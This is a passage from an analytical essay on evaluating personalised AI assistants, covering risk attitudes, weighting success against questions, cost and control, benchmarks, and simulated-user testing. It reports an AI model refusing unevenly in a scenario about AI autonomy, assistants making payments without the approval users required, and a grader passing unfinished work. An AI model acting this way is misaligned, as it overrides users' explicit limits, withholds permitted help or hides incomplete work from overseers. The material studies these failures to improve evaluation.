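On average, two questions worked as well as the written instructions if they were hard pairs or Allais-type pairs. Two easy pairs raised the score only to 68%. But results varied between people. Choices worked better for 46% of them, instructions for 28%, and the two tied for the rest.

The human-written instructions probably did worse than choices because people struggle to describe how they choose. AI-written instructions closed most of the gap, so text can convey the information. The AI-written instructions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the human ones, and used the words "expected" and "value" far more often. Choices also had a larger advantage for people who showed more Allais-type reversals, since people whose choices don't follow a simple rule find it harder to write the rule down. For people with no reversals, the two methods did about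 equally well. Each additional reversal, up to four, was associated with a drop of 4.1 percentage points for instructions but only 2.6 for choices.

People couldn't tell which method suited them. Ellis and Huang asked them to pick one of the two AIs to decide for them. Among those for whom the choice made a difference, 56% picked the better AI, which is not significantly more than chance. Most people picked the AI they expected to do better, but their expectations were often wrong. An evaluator therefore shouldn't treat a user's confidence in her own instructions as evidence that they work.

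When assistants had both a user's choices and her instructions, and the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 followed them 49% of the time. Two assistants with identical information about a user could therefore give her different levels of risk.

These results seem to conflict with the advice of Clatterbuck and colleagues, who consider hypothetical lottery choices unreliable and prefer to ask people about their general willingness to take risks. In the studies they review, different lottery methods disagree about which people are more cautious. Holt and Laury found that people were more cautious with real money than with imaginary money, and that they became more cautious as the stakes rose only when the money was real. By contrast, a survey of about 22,000 Germans by Dohmen and colleagues found that a question about willingness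 to take risks, answered from 0 to 10, predicted people's behaviour in lotteries with real payments.

The two positions are compatible. Ellis and Huang used real payments and predicted lottery choices from very similar lottery choices, but they did not test whether those choices predict how early someone goes to the airport. The 0-to-10 question is coarser but covers more of life, though people's answers about different areas, such as driving, health and money, correlate at only about 0.5. A sensible procedure would start with the general question and add two or three difficult choices from the assistant's own domain. Clatterbuck and colleagues propose something similar, with five broad classes of user. A traveller who answers 0 or 1 gets to the airport six hours before an international flight, and one who answers 9 or 10 gets there an hour before. The assistant then adjusts the user's class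 based on what the user does.

### What models do by default

If nobody tells the assistant about the user's risk attitude, it uses its own default. Mikaelson and colleagues find that newer models have mostly become risk-neutral. Among OpenAI's full-size models, GPT-4.1 had a certainty equivalent of 7.57 in the 20-token test, while the later GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 reached 9.29 and 9.49. GPT-4.1 would, by coincidence, have suited the cautious traveller almost perfectly, while GPT-5.6 makes both errors in the table of fares.

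They also tested whether it matters who gets the tokens. In one version the model chose for itself, and in another it chose for a human and had to estimate what that person would prefer.

| Model | Choosing for itself | Choosing for a human |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.64 | 9.46 |
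| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 | 9.48 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 |

Five of the nine models were reliably more cautious for a human than for themselves. The other four (DeepSeek, Sonnet, GPT and Qwen) showed no meaningful difference. The models had no information about the person, so the lower figures are guesses about people in general. That extra caution would suit a cautious user like the traveller but annoy a risk-neutral one like Ben.

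Claude Opus 5 is the main exception to the trend. Across a wider set of 21 situations, most models were slightly risk-averse, but Opus 5 was considerably more so than the other frontier models. It was strongly risk-averse in 6 of 13 realistic scenarios. In one, a manager of teachers' pensions chooses between a fund with a steady return and one that returns either 12% or 2% a year. Opus 5 worked out that the riskier fund had the higher average return, then rejected it because a shortfall would hurt retired teachers who couldn't make up the loss. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were also strongly risk-averse in the pension scenario, but treated the other scenarios much like plain lotteries.

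By Mikaelson and colleagues' own numbers, Opus 5 was the least stable of the four models in their stability comparison, although they describe it as "substantially more stable than the other models". Those numbers measure variation, so a higher number means a less stable model. When they repeated the same prompt, the standard deviation of Opus 5's certainty equivalent was 0.312 tokens, and no other model's exceeded 0.034. Showing the offers together instead of one at a time moved Opus 5's certainty equivalent by 1.459 tokens and didn't move the other three models' at all. That shift is nearly three-quarters of the 2-token gap between the traveller and her assistant, so a tester who used only one layout could easily misjudge how well Opus 5 matches a user.

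Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer so often that Mikaelson and colleagues left it out of the main analysis. They describe this as extreme risk aversion, but in a scenario about how much autonomy an AI should have, the model refused 89% of the time when the prompt described the gamble first and 1% of the time when the prompt described the sure option first. A real aversion to risk wouldn't depend on the order of the options, so it is safer to treat the refusals as missing data.

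The other models seem to have become risk-neutral because the newer ones pay less attention to the story around the numbers. Among the choices that maximised the average, the share in which the model ignored the scenario altogether rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. Better arithmetic doesn't seem to be the reason, since most of the older models had usually worked out the average correctly before choosing an option that didn't maximise it. This evidence comes from the models' written explanations, which may not reflect how they actually decided.

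If the explanations are accurate, they matter for users who give reasons. Suppose Ana tells the assistant she is flying to her sister's wedding. She would presumably pay more than usual to be sure of arriving, but an assistant that looks only at prices and probabilities would buy the same ticket as it would for a weekend away. Testers can check for this by keeping the fares and odds fixed, changing the purpose of the trip, and seeing whether the assistant's switching point moves as the user's does.

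### What a risk-neutral default means for cautious users

Most people in Holt and Laury's experiments were risk-averse, so a risk-neutral assistant will tend to take more risk than its users want. These errors don't cancel out across users as random errors would. They also may not show up in an average satisfaction score, because most gambles with a decent average outcome turn out well for many users.

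Over many small decisions, though, risk neutrality may serve even a cautious person well. Clatterbuck and colleagues give the example of a coin flip that wins $1,000 or loses $750. Many people would refuse a single flip, but a hundred flips gain $12,500 on average, with only about a 7% chance of losing money overall. An assistant that buys a hundred train tickets a year for the same user is in a similar position, provided the user can absorb the occasional loss and the losses don't all come at once. Gains and losses don't average out this way for one-off decisions, such as buying a house or taking a once-in-a-lifetime trip.

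Some models become more careful as the stakes rise. Mikaelson and colleagues offered gambles with averages from $10 to $10 million, each paying either half or one and a half times the average. The risk premium of GPT-5.6 Sol rose from zero to about 8% of the average, that of Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash from about 5% to 15%, and that of Sonnet 5 from 10% to 24%. Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick stayed within 4% of neutral throughout. A trial with small purchases therefore won't show how an assistant handles large ones. Sonnet 5, the most cautious of these models with large sums of money, was risk-neutral with tokens.

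A mismatch in attitude can also be worth accepting if the assistant knows more than the user. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) analyses this mathematically for a person and an AI that both maximise expected utility. The person would hand over every possible decision only to an AI whose values almost perfectly match her own, but she may accept a much looser match for one kind of decision if the AI has more accurate beliefs or better options.

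In the traveller's example, suppose the refundable fare is €210, so on her own she would buy it and save €90 for certain. The assistant can read her calendar and emails. Half the time, they show a 90% chance that the meeting will go ahead as planned. Otherwise, they show a 10% chance. A risk-neutral assistant buys the non-refundable ticket in the first case and the refundable one in the second. This gives her a 45% chance of saving €200, a 50% chance of saving €90 and a 5% chance of saving nothing. If her utility is the saving raised to the power 0.71, which fits her certainty equivalent of €75 for the original gamble, this prospect is worth about as much to her as a sure €129. She is therefore better off with the assistant, even though it is less risk-averse than she is. An evaluation that only compared their risk attitudes would miss this benefit.

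### From lotteries to real tasks

Mikaelson and colleagues caution that a model's answers to lottery questions may not predict what it does when it acts on its own, citing evidence that models' stated preferences correlate only weakly with their behaviour as agents. The gambles they test also all have even odds, whereas the risks that worry users most, such as a lost passport or an emptied account, are unlikely and severe.

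Lotteries also state the odds, but in a real task the assistant has to estimate them. Suppose it is risk-neutral but thinks the traveller's meeting has a 30% chance of moving, when the true chance is 50%. It then values the non-refundable ticket at 0.7 × €200 = €140 in savings and buys it whenever the refundable fare is above €160. It looks strongly risk-seeking to an observer who knows the true odds. Telling the assistant to be more careful might hide the problem without fixing the estimate, so testers should record its probability estimates as well as its choices.

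The structure of a task can change a risk-neutral assistant's behaviour even when its estimates are right. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies an ideal planner that has to stop when its resources run out. In the paper's example, an assistant tries to maximise a user's satisfaction, scored as +10 for a satisfied reaction, −20 for a dissatisfied one and −100 for a very dissatisfied one. A moderate answer has a 90% chance of satisfying the user and a 10% chance of leaving them dissatisfied, so it averages 7. A very detailed answer has a 95% chance of satisfying them and a 5% chance of leaving them very dissatisfied, so it averages 4.5, which is clearly worse.

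Now suppose the user has only 10 points of patience left and will end the conversation when they are gone. The assistant can't lose more than those 10 points, however angry the user gets. For the assistant, the moderate answer is now worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 and the detailed one 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9, so it picks the answer that is worse for the user. When many rounds remain, the same threat of being cut off can instead make the assistant too cautious, because it would lose all the later rewards if the conversation ended early. This assistant would be classified as risk-neutral on a lottery test, and neither behaviour could be predicted from that result.

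The most direct test builds the price list into the task. On a replica of a booking site, a tester can vary the refundable fare from €150 to €250, keep the non-refundable fare at €100, and state in the user's request how likely the meeting is to move. The tester repeats the task at each refundable fare, and the curve showing how often the assistant chooses that fare gives the assistant's certainty equivalent in euros. The user chooses between the same fares, ideally with some real money at stake.

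Three versions of the request would separate the likely causes of a mismatch. The first includes no information about Ana and shows the assistant's default. The second adds her earlier choices or written instructions and tests whether the assistant can work out her attitude to risk. The third adds an explicit rule, such as "pay up to €225 for a refundable ticket", and tests whether the assistant follows her attitude without having to infer it. Further runs could leave out the odds and let the assistant find them in the calendar, which is closer to what Ana would ask it to do.

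## Weighing the result against effort, time, money and control

A full test of an assistant measures how often it succeeds, how many questions it asks, how long it takes, how much money it spends, and how often it acts without permission. Someone choosing between two assistants has to decide how much each of these matters. An assistant that asks more questions and makes fewer mistakes could be better or worse, depending on how much the user minds questions and mistakes. A risk premium measures how much money a user would give up for certainty, but the other trade-offs need to be measured too.

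### PARADISE: letting users' ratings set the weights

Walker, Litman and colleagues (1997), in *PARADISE*, proposed taking the prices from users' own ratings. They designed the method for systems that people talked to, for example to ask about train times. It scores a conversation as

performance = α × N(κ) − Σ wᵢ × N(cᵢ).

- κ (kappa) is task success, corrected for luck. Suppose a caller needs a train and the key lists the right departure city, arrival city, part of the day and departure time. P(A) is the share of such details that match the key across many calls, and P(E) is the share that would match by chance. Then κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E)), which is 1 when everything matches and 0 when the matches are no better than chance.
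- Each cᵢ is a cost, such as the number of utterances in the call or the number spent on repairing misunderstandings.
- N puts the measures on a common scale by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. If calls average 39 utterances with a standard deviation of 19, a call with 58 utterances gets a 1.
- α and the wᵢ are the weights. Users rate their satisfaction after each call, and a linear regression finds the weights that best predict those ratings from success and costs.

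Walker and colleagues illustrate the method with invented data on two timetable systems. One confirms each detail with a separate question. The other slips what it heard into its next question, which is quicker but leaves more errors. The regression on 16 invented callers gives

performance = 0.40 × N(κ) − 0.78 × N(repairs).

The total number of utterances is left out because it is almost redundant with the number of repairs (their correlation is 0.91). The careful system scores −0.44 on average and the quick one +0.44. The careful system scores lower even though it succeeds more often, because its callers had 27 repair utterances on average, compared with about 10 for the quick one, and repairs have nearly twice the weight of success. With so few callers, the difference falls just short of statistical significance.

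Once researchers have the weights, they can score new conversations without asking anyone for a rating, as long as the weights still apply to the new system, task and users. Walker and colleagues warn against assuming that they do.

### What the regression assumes

Because the formula adds its terms, a question lowers the score by the same amount whether the task succeeds or fails. Real users may resent five questions only when they end up with the wrong ticket. The formula is also linear, so the tenth question lowers the score as much as the first. Walker and colleagues acknowledge that later data might contradict the additive form, in which case a researcher could transform the data or add terms for combinations of measures.

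The weights also depend on how much each measure varied in the sample. *Evaluating Competing Agent Strategies for a Voice Email Agent* (Walker, Hindle and colleagues, 1997) applied PARADISE to 36 calls, three by each of 12 real users. The resulting formula, 0.63 × N(speech recognition) − 0.32 × N(user turns), explained 42% of the variance in satisfaction. It gave task success no weight. The users presumably cared about getting their messages, but 33 of the calls succeeded, so success could explain little of the difference in their ratings. *Empirically Evaluating an Adaptable Spoken Dialogue System* reports weights of 0.33 for task success and −0.14 for elapsed time in a train timetable system, but that doesn't mean train passengers care more about success than email users do.

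Unapproved payments would pose the same problem. If no assistant in the test pays without asking, the regression can't estimate a weight for it, and if it happens once, the weight depends on a single rating. Regression is therefore worst at estimating weights for rare and serious events, which are often what matters most to someone like Ana.

PARADISE also fits one set of weights for everybody. The *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) describes a larger test with 544 conversations on three systems. A formula fitted to 90% of the conversations explained 50% of the variance in the rest, but one fitted to novices explained only 4% of the variance among experienced users. Some of that drop may come from the system the experienced users called, which handled voice dialling and messages. But a formula fitted to the email system's users explained 36% of the variance on the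 dialling system, so the change of users probably mattered more.

### Two assistants for Ana and Ben

A single set of weights can hide the fact that users would prefer different assistants. In an invented example, Assistant X succeeds on 90% of bookings, asks no questions and makes one unapproved payment per booking. Assistant Y succeeds on 85%, asks two questions per booking and never pays without approval. If a successful booking is worth 1, Ana subtracts 0.02 for each question and 0.30 for each unapproved payment, while Ben subtracts 0.10 for each question and nothing for unapproved payments.

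| | Assistant X | Assistant Y |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 | 0.85 − 2 × 0.02 = 0.81 |
| Ben | 0.90 | 0.85 − 2 × 0.10 = 0.65 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.73 |

X has the higher average, so a leaderboard would rank it first, although Ana is much better off with Y. Averaging the weights before scoring gives the same result. The averaged weights, which match neither Ana's nor Ben's, subtract 0.06 per question and 0.15 per payment, giving X a score of 0.75 and Y a score of 0.73.

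The order of the averages is also sensitive to small changes. It reverses if Ana's loss per unapproved payment is above 0.34 instead of 0.30, or if more than about 54% of users are like Ana. Giving Y to Ana and X to Ben would raise the average to 0.855, a much bigger gain than choosing the better assistant for both. One assistant with a setting for approvals might achieve the same gain.

Averaging the two users' losses, which are measured in successful bookings, also assumes that a booking is equally valuable to both. That assumption is dubious if Ben books weekend trips and Ana books flights to see a sick parent, and no rating scale can show whether it is true.

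Weights like these can help interpret real results. Ning and colleagues raised Claude Sonnet 5's success rate by 14.6 percentage points by instructing it to ask about gaps first, but it also asked roughly 1.4 more questions per task, counting both useful and needless ones. With Ana's weight of 0.02 per question, the net gain is 0.146 − 0.027, or about 0.12. With Ben's weight of 0.10, the extra questions cancel almost the whole benefit.

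### How far individual rankings differ from the average

If most people ranked assistants in the same order, the split between Ana and Ben would hardly matter in practice. Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, tested whether they do, using votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models and pick the better one. Of the 13,383 users in a public dataset, they kept the 115 who had voted at least 25 times. They ranked the 20 models for each user and correlated that ranking with the overall one, leaving out models the user had never judged.

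The rankings use two methods, Elo and the Bradley–Terry model. Elo, which comes from chess, adjusts a model's rating after every vote and raises it more for a win over a highly rated opponent. The Bradley–Terry model gives each language model a strength β, assumes model a beats model b with probability β_a / (β_a + β_b), and finds the strengths that best fit all of a user's votes.

With Bradley–Terry, the average correlation between a user's ranking and the overall ranking was 0.04, and it was below 0.1 for 66 of the 115 users (57%). With Elo, the average was 0.43, and the correlation was below 0.5 for about 70% of users. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that aggregate rankings fail most users.

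There are probably too few votes to support so strong a conclusion. The average user entered 59 different prompts, and each vote involves two models, so a user who saw all 20 models judged each one about six times. A user with only 25 votes judged each model two or three times. Rankings based on so few votes would differ a lot from the overall ranking even if everyone had the same taste. The gap between the two methods also suggests that there were too few votes, since both methods used the same ones. Bradley–Terry gives an extreme score to a model that happened to win or lose all of its few comparisons, while Elo keeps the model's score fairly close to its starting value. Gârbacea and colleagues instead take the gap as a sign that Bradley–Terry is more sensitive to individual preferences.

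Splitting each user's votes in half and ranking the models separately on each half would help decide between these explanations. If a user's two rankings barely agree with each other, that user's disagreement with the overall ranking is weak evidence of a difference in taste.

Some evidence suggests that part of the variation is real. A model given data on what each user asked about and how they wrote predicted their Elo ratings with 35% less error than giving everyone the average, and their Bradley–Terry scores with 12% less. But this test covered only 18 users, and the researchers had used the same 18 to choose the model's design, which tends to make predictions look more accurate than they are. The votes also concern chat answers rather than completed tasks. The 57% is therefore not an estimate of how many people would choose a different assistant from the majority.

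### When complete work conflicts with control

Asking people to choose between two imperfect assistants shows more directly what they would trade. Oh, Do and colleagues (2026) did this in *Foundations of Proactive Agents* with 30 students and professionals who regularly used language models. They studied assistants that start useful work without being asked. They use *intervention depth* to mean how far an assistant acts alone, from preparing material to suggesting a change to carrying it out.

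In one scenario, a user taking a language class wants the assistant to book a review session with notes on three phrases, but to get confirmation before adding anything. One assistant adds the session with complete notes and reports afterwards. The other asks first, but leaves out one of the three translations. Participants imagined being the user and chose which assistant they would give the task to. Each participant judged two scenarios in which the user required approval and two in which the user had delegated the whole job. For comparison, they also chose between assistants with equally good content.

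| Choice | Preferred the assistant with the right intervention depth |
|---|---|
| Equal content | 88.3% |
| Its content incomplete, user required approval | 68.3% |
| Its content incomplete, user had delegated the job | 15.0% |

Most participants accepted a missing detail in return for being asked when the user required approval. When the user had delegated the job, 85% preferred the assistant that asked needlessly but produced complete content. Participants therefore minded an unauthorised action far more than an unnecessary question, so a weighted formula needs a separate weight for each mistake.

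A second explanation is that a missing translation matters less when the assistant asks first, because the user can fix it before approving. If the assistant has already added the session, the user has to notice the gap and go back to fix it. How much an incomplete result matters would then depend on whether the assistant asked, which PARADISE's additive formula can't represent.

The percentages also don't show how large an omission people would accept in return for being asked, because they depend on the size of the omission tested. Far fewer people would probably accept a session on the wrong day. To find the limit, a tester could offer people a series of choices in which the omission gradually gets worse.

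Timing also mattered a great deal. Participants accepted correct help in only 26.7% of cases when it competed with their current work, for instance by using up an allowance they needed before a deadline. They accepted help prepared overnight in 97.8% of cases, even though it contained errors they would have to fix the next day. Even when immediate help took only ten minutes to review and threatened no deadline, participants chose the overnight version in 64.4% of cases. A test that scored only the quality of the work would rank the immediate help above the overnight help that participants preferred.

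Oh and colleagues also had participants read week-long records of an assistant's work and rate their trust on three of the days, from 1 to 5. The task results were always correct. When the assistant followed the user's wishes about approval and then violated them, trust fell by 1.86 points on average. In the reverse order, trust rose by only 1.27. In a record with one violation in the middle, trust started at 4.43 and recovered only to 3.43, although participants rated the last action as highly appropriate. A formula that subtracts a fixed amount per violation misses this lasting damage because it gives the same weekly total wherever the violation falls.

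All these results come from 30 people reading about someone else's assistant. They seem to have judged from that user's position, since they chose the assistant that respected the user's wishes about as often when those wishes differed from their own (90.6%) as when they matched (85.7%). It is less certain whether they would make the same choices about their own calendars.

### Equal weights and changing preferences

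Many benchmarks avoid having to find weights by making them all equal. *ACCORD* (2026) does this for outcome preferences in 100 shopping and 100 travel scenarios with simulated users. Its Outcome Score is zero if the assistant misses the user's basic goal. Otherwise it is the plain average of how well the result meets each preference, from 0 to 1.

In one shopping scenario, a user with lactose intolerance and gluten sensitivity wants a protein powder. The user has six preferences, which illustrate the four ways that preferences can behave in the benchmark:

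- The powder must be dairy-free and gluten-free and cost at most $45. The user doesn't mention these requirements until the assistant asks.
- It should be free of genetically modified ingredients, but the user is flexible, so a powder that fails on this still earns 0.4 for the preference.
- The user wants strawberry flavour, which isn't available with the rest. If the assistant explains this, the user settles for vanilla, and vanilla then earns full marks.
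- The user wants a pack of 19 servings but says so only if the assistant mentions that size. This represents a preference that people form when they see what is on offer.

Equal weighting can give a serious failure the same score as a trivial one. A powder that meets every preference except dairy-free scores 5/6, or 0.83, even though it could make the user ill. A dairy-free powder that is wrong only in pack size, which is barely a nuisance, gets the same score. Partial credit reduces the penalty for missing flexible preferences, but the score still doesn't give essential preferences more weight than trivial ones.

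The benchmark also reports a stricter measure, Perfect Outcome, which requires full marks on every preference. In travel planning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 had nearly the same Outcome Score (0.810 and 0.802), but Claude achieved a Perfect Outcome in 21% of scenarios and DeepSeek in 13%. Perfect Outcome has the opposite fault, because the wrong pack size fails a scenario just as powder containing milk does. It is also harder to achieve with more preferences. If an assistant has an 80% chance of meeting each preference, independently of the others, it will meet all of them 33% of the time when there are five and 9% of the time when there are eleven. The travel scenarios average about 11 preferences and the shopping scenarios about 5, so their Perfect Outcome rates aren't comparable.

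Neither measure lowers the score for asking questions, unless the assistant asks so many that it runs out of turns. This happened to Llama 3.1 when the researchers made it decide at every step whether it was uncertain and, if so, ask the user. In the shopping episodes it finished, the average number of messages it sent rose from 4.6 to 10.2. Its Outcome Score rose from 0.644 to 0.703, but that score covers only the episodes in which it bought something, and their share fell from 72% to 56%. When unfinished episodes are counted as zero, its score fell from 0.464 to 0.394. *ACCORD* acknowledges that it doesn't measure frustration or trust.

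Changing preferences also affect how an evaluator should set the weights. If the user agrees to vanilla after hearing that strawberry is unavailable, the score should follow the later choice. But if the assistant never checked the stock and wrongly said that strawberry had sold out, the user's agreement should count for much less. The evaluator therefore has to record both the new preference and the reason for the change.

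### Limits that nothing can offset

In a weighted sum, good results elsewhere can outweigh any fault. With Ana's weights, an assistant could make up for an unapproved payment by asking 15 fewer questions. If she would never accept that exchange, the ban on unapproved payments should be a hard limit, and a run that breaks it should fail however well the rest went. X would then score 0 for Ana, and the average over both users would be 0.45 for X and 0.73 for Y.

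Levy, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *ST-WebAgentBench*, built such limits into a benchmark of 375 web tasks with rules attached, including rules to ask before irreversible actions. Their measure, Completion under Policy, is

CuP = C × 1[no violations],

where C is 1 if the assistant completes the task and 0 if not, and the second factor is 1 only if the assistant broke none of the rules. The three assistants they tested completed 24.3% of tasks on average, but only 15.0% without a violation. Those rates describe old systems, but the gap shows how much a completion rate can leave out. Multiplying by C also stops an assistant from getting a good score by doing nothing, which would respect every prohibition.

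*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) applies the same principle to 555 customer-service and business tasks. A run succeeds only if it passes every check for its task. In one run, the assistant gave the right answer and took the required actions in the right order, but it checked out a $15.50 order twice. Only the check on the final records failed, because they showed double the expected loyalty points. The run passed the other three checks, so a weighted average might have made it look decent.

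A limit makes sense when the harm is serious or hard to undo, when the assistant can always comply by stopping or asking, and when a checker can recognise a violation reliably. It also makes sense when the user has no authority to waive the rule. Levy and colleagues rank an organisation's rules above the user's preferences, so an unapproved payment doesn't become acceptable to the employer because the employee is happy with it.

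But people often say "never" when they mean "hardly ever". A tester can check by asking Ana what the assistant should do if only one seat is left on the plane and her phone is off. If she would rather have the ticket, her rule has an exception, such as "unless you can't reach me and it costs less than €200". An evaluation that treated her first statement as absolute would penalise the assistant for doing what she wanted.

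Limits apply to each run, but no assistant is perfectly reliable, so a buyer still has to decide what rate of violations is tolerable. Small tests can easily miss rare violations. An assistant that pays without approval in 1% of bookings has a 37% chance of completing 100 test bookings without a violation. It takes about 300 runs without a violation to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%.

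### Reporting the scores separately

Weights suit small, frequent demands that a user would trade off against each other, such as questions, minutes and euros, provided the evaluator has measured the weights of that user or similar users. An evaluator who publishes results for many different users usually doesn't have these weights, so it is better to report each score separately, as a profile, and let readers apply their own.

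Oh and colleagues' results show how a combined score could hide a decline in one of its parts. They write their overall aim as a weighted sum of three scores but report the scores separately. When Claude Opus 5 ran in a program called OpenClaw instead of Claude Code, its score for useful work rose from 62.7 to 67.4 out of 100. It also put urgent work first and postponed the rest in 62% of the relevant cases, up from 41%. But the share of tasks in which it matched the user's preferred intervention depth fell from 54% to 50%. An equally weighted average would rise by about 7 points, which could lead a user who cares mainly about control to switch to OpenClaw even though it serves them slightly worse.

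A profile can also show why an assistant failed. On the tasks with explicit prohibitions in *CRM-Agent-Bench*, the 16 systems broke a prohibition in 8.8% of runs and met all the requirements in 66.8%. In the other runs, about a quarter of the total, they respected every prohibition but got something else wrong, which more caution wouldn't have fixed. Banerjee and colleagues also report time and cost separately from the success rate. This matters most among the leaders, because the top eight systems are within 3 percentage points of each other on success but differ sharply in cost.

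Profiles leave the hardest step, weighing the scores, to readers, who may not know their own weights and may look only at the first column. A report with 14 process preferences and several measures of effort, time and money would overwhelm most people. As a practical compromise, Ana could rule out any assistant that pays without approval more often than she can tolerate, then rank the rest by a weighted sum of success, questions, time and price. The evaluator should publish the separate scores along with the ranking, and say how much each weight can vary before the order changes. Ben could then drop the limit on unapproved payments, give questions a larger penalty and get a different winner from the same test.

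## Testing with simulated users and model judges

Ruling out rare unapproved payments takes about 300 test bookings without one. Simulated users make this practical because they can rebook the same cancelled flight hundreds of times, which real travellers won't do, and they cost very little. Li and colleagues estimate that the simulated users' replies and ratings, together with all the automated judging, cost about $202 for the 3,330 runs of *PersonaCUABench*, or six cents per run. The assistant's own work cost an average of $1.60 per run.

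The saving is worthwhile only if simulated ratings resemble those real people would give. Whether they do depends partly on how carefully the tester sets up the simulation and partly on how well a language model can imitate a user.

### Setting up the test

The procedure has seven steps, and published benchmarks contain mistakes at most of them.

1. Hold the task fixed. Ana and Ben should face the same cancelled flight, free seats and prices. For *PrefIx*, Li and colleagues had a language model turn scripted conversations into looser instructions that kept the original details, so the original list of correct actions still applied. The usual mistake is to let the simulated user change the task while rewording it. Success then falls for some users even when the assistant did what they asked. Running the original request word for word as well makes this visible.
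2. Write the user's profile. It has to include the preference under test, stated as an action, such as "wants to see the price and say yes before the assistant pays". Testers sometimes write a rich description of age, income and temperament instead, and much of it never reaches the assistant. When a model judge read only the simulated users' messages in *PersonaCUABench*, it found just 15.4% of the profile dimensions clearly expressed. Real people don't mention everything about themselves either, but an assistant can't adapt to a trait that never shows. The model playing the user may also fall back on its own habits. Of the 329 contradictions that the judge found, 168 came from experts whose profile called for every detail but who asked for a brief answer.
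3. Hide the profile from the assistant, which should see only the conversation and the website. A profile can leak through instructions that both models share, or through a name the assistant recognises, which is why the MemPABench team tested its television characters under changed names. If an assistant beats chance across a balanced set of users before any of them has reacted to anything, it has probably seen a clue.
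4. Let preferences show only through reactions. The *PrefIx* instructions forbid the simulated user to state a preference, yet one sample behaviour for a user who wants every action confirmed is to interrupt with "confirm before continuing". An assistant that reads this has nothing left to infer, and it will seem to adapt perfectly after one message. The opposite mistake is a user who thanks the assistant whatever it does. In that case an assistant with a memory will do no better than one without.
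5. Confirm that every setting is feasible and leads to a different record. Two scripted assistants make a quick check, one that always asks before paying and one that never asks. The first should pass for Ana and fail for Ben, and the second should do the reverse. If both assistants pass for both users, the task can't measure the preference. The proactive and reactive settings in *PrefIx*, which share one expected action, would fail this check.
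6. Score the run, with separate scores for task success, for the match with the user's setting and for the user's rating. Testers often trust the checker without reading any runs. In one *PersonaCUABench* task, the assistant had to find a cheap place for a group to stay and share it in the group chat. It found a listing and said that it hadn't sent the link, but the checker gave full marks because its code tested only the search. A pass whose final message admits to unfinished work is a sign of this kind of fault.
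7. Validate the scores against people. Many teams ask a few people to read the records and rate them. This tests whether outside readers agree with the model, but not whether the user was satisfied. Readers can recognise the problem when none of a study's human raters had used the assistant.

### What PrefIx measured

Li and colleagues used *PrefIx* to test whether assistants serve users better when they can learn how those users like to work. GPT-4.1 played the users, each with one process preference. Four models (Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2) attempted 283 tasks under two conditions. In the baseline, the assistant received general instructions. In the other condition, it was also told to infer the user's preference and given a sample of earlier conversation in which the user's reactions hinted at it.

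Nobody told the assistant the preference directly, but in both conditions its instructions listed all the possible settings and the tool calls each one required. Inferring the preference was therefore closer to answering a multiple-choice question than it would be with a real user.

The same four models then acted as judges. For each score, a judge received the user's preference, the expected sequence of calls, the full record (with the assistant's confirmations and notices logged as tool calls) and a description of each rating from 1 to 5. It had to ignore whether the task was completed correctly.

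Seven of the scores cover the user's experience: the timing of the assistant's initiatives, coherence, staying with the user's intent, keeping commitments, efficiency, the mental effort required of the user, and overall experience. An eighth covers the match with the user's preference.

| Assistant | Experience, baseline | Experience, with history | Gain | Preference match, baseline | Preference match, with history |
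|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.75 | 4.19 | 11.6% | 3.14 | 4.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.18 | 3.55 | 11.4% | 3.21 | 3.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.57 | 3.70 | 3.8% | 3.43 | 3.98 |
| Kimi K2 | 3.67 | 3.80 | 3.6% | 3.32 | 3.46 |

The gains in experience range from 0.13 to 0.44 points. Points are a better unit than percentages here because the percentages depend on where the scale starts. If the same five ratings ran from 0 to 4, Gemini's 0.44-point gain would be 16% instead of 11.6%.

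Some of the gain may not come from the user's history, because the instructions also differed in other ways. Both versions warned the assistant that it would lose marks for leaving out a necessary message. Only the version with the history also warned that it would lose marks for unnecessary messages and encouraged it to make several tool calls in one turn. Those two additions could make any assistant less tiresome, even without the history. A fairer control would keep the instructions the same and swap the histories. If Ana's assistant improved just as much after reading Ben's history, the improvement would not be due to personalisation.

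The share of correct tool calls also rose for all four models when they had the history. The judges were told to ignore correctness, but a conversation in which the work goes well probably also reads better.

### What the reliability figures mean

The four judges often disagreed. Li and colleagues report the *intraclass correlation* (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between conversations rather than from differences between judges or noise. For a single judge, the ICC was between 0.49 and 0.58, depending on the score. For the average of all four, it was between 0.795 and 0.846, which they call strong reliability.

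The second set of figures follows from the first. If one judge has reliability r, the average of k similar judges has reliability

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

With r = 0.495 and k = 4, this gives 0.80. Ten such judges would reach 0.91, even though none of them would be judging any better. Averaging works because it cancels the errors that judges make independently, but it leaves any bias they share. If all four models give higher scores to an assistant that explains itself at length, their scores for Ben's conversations will agree and all be wrong.

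The models under test also served as judges, so each assistant gave itself a quarter of its marks. Recalculating the averages without those marks would show how much self-grading affected the results.

Li and colleagues also report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.943, which measures internal consistency across the seven experience scores rather than across the four judges. When the scores have similar spreads, alpha follows the same formula, with k as the number of scores and r as their average correlation. With seven scores, an alpha of 0.943 implies an average correlation of about 0.70.

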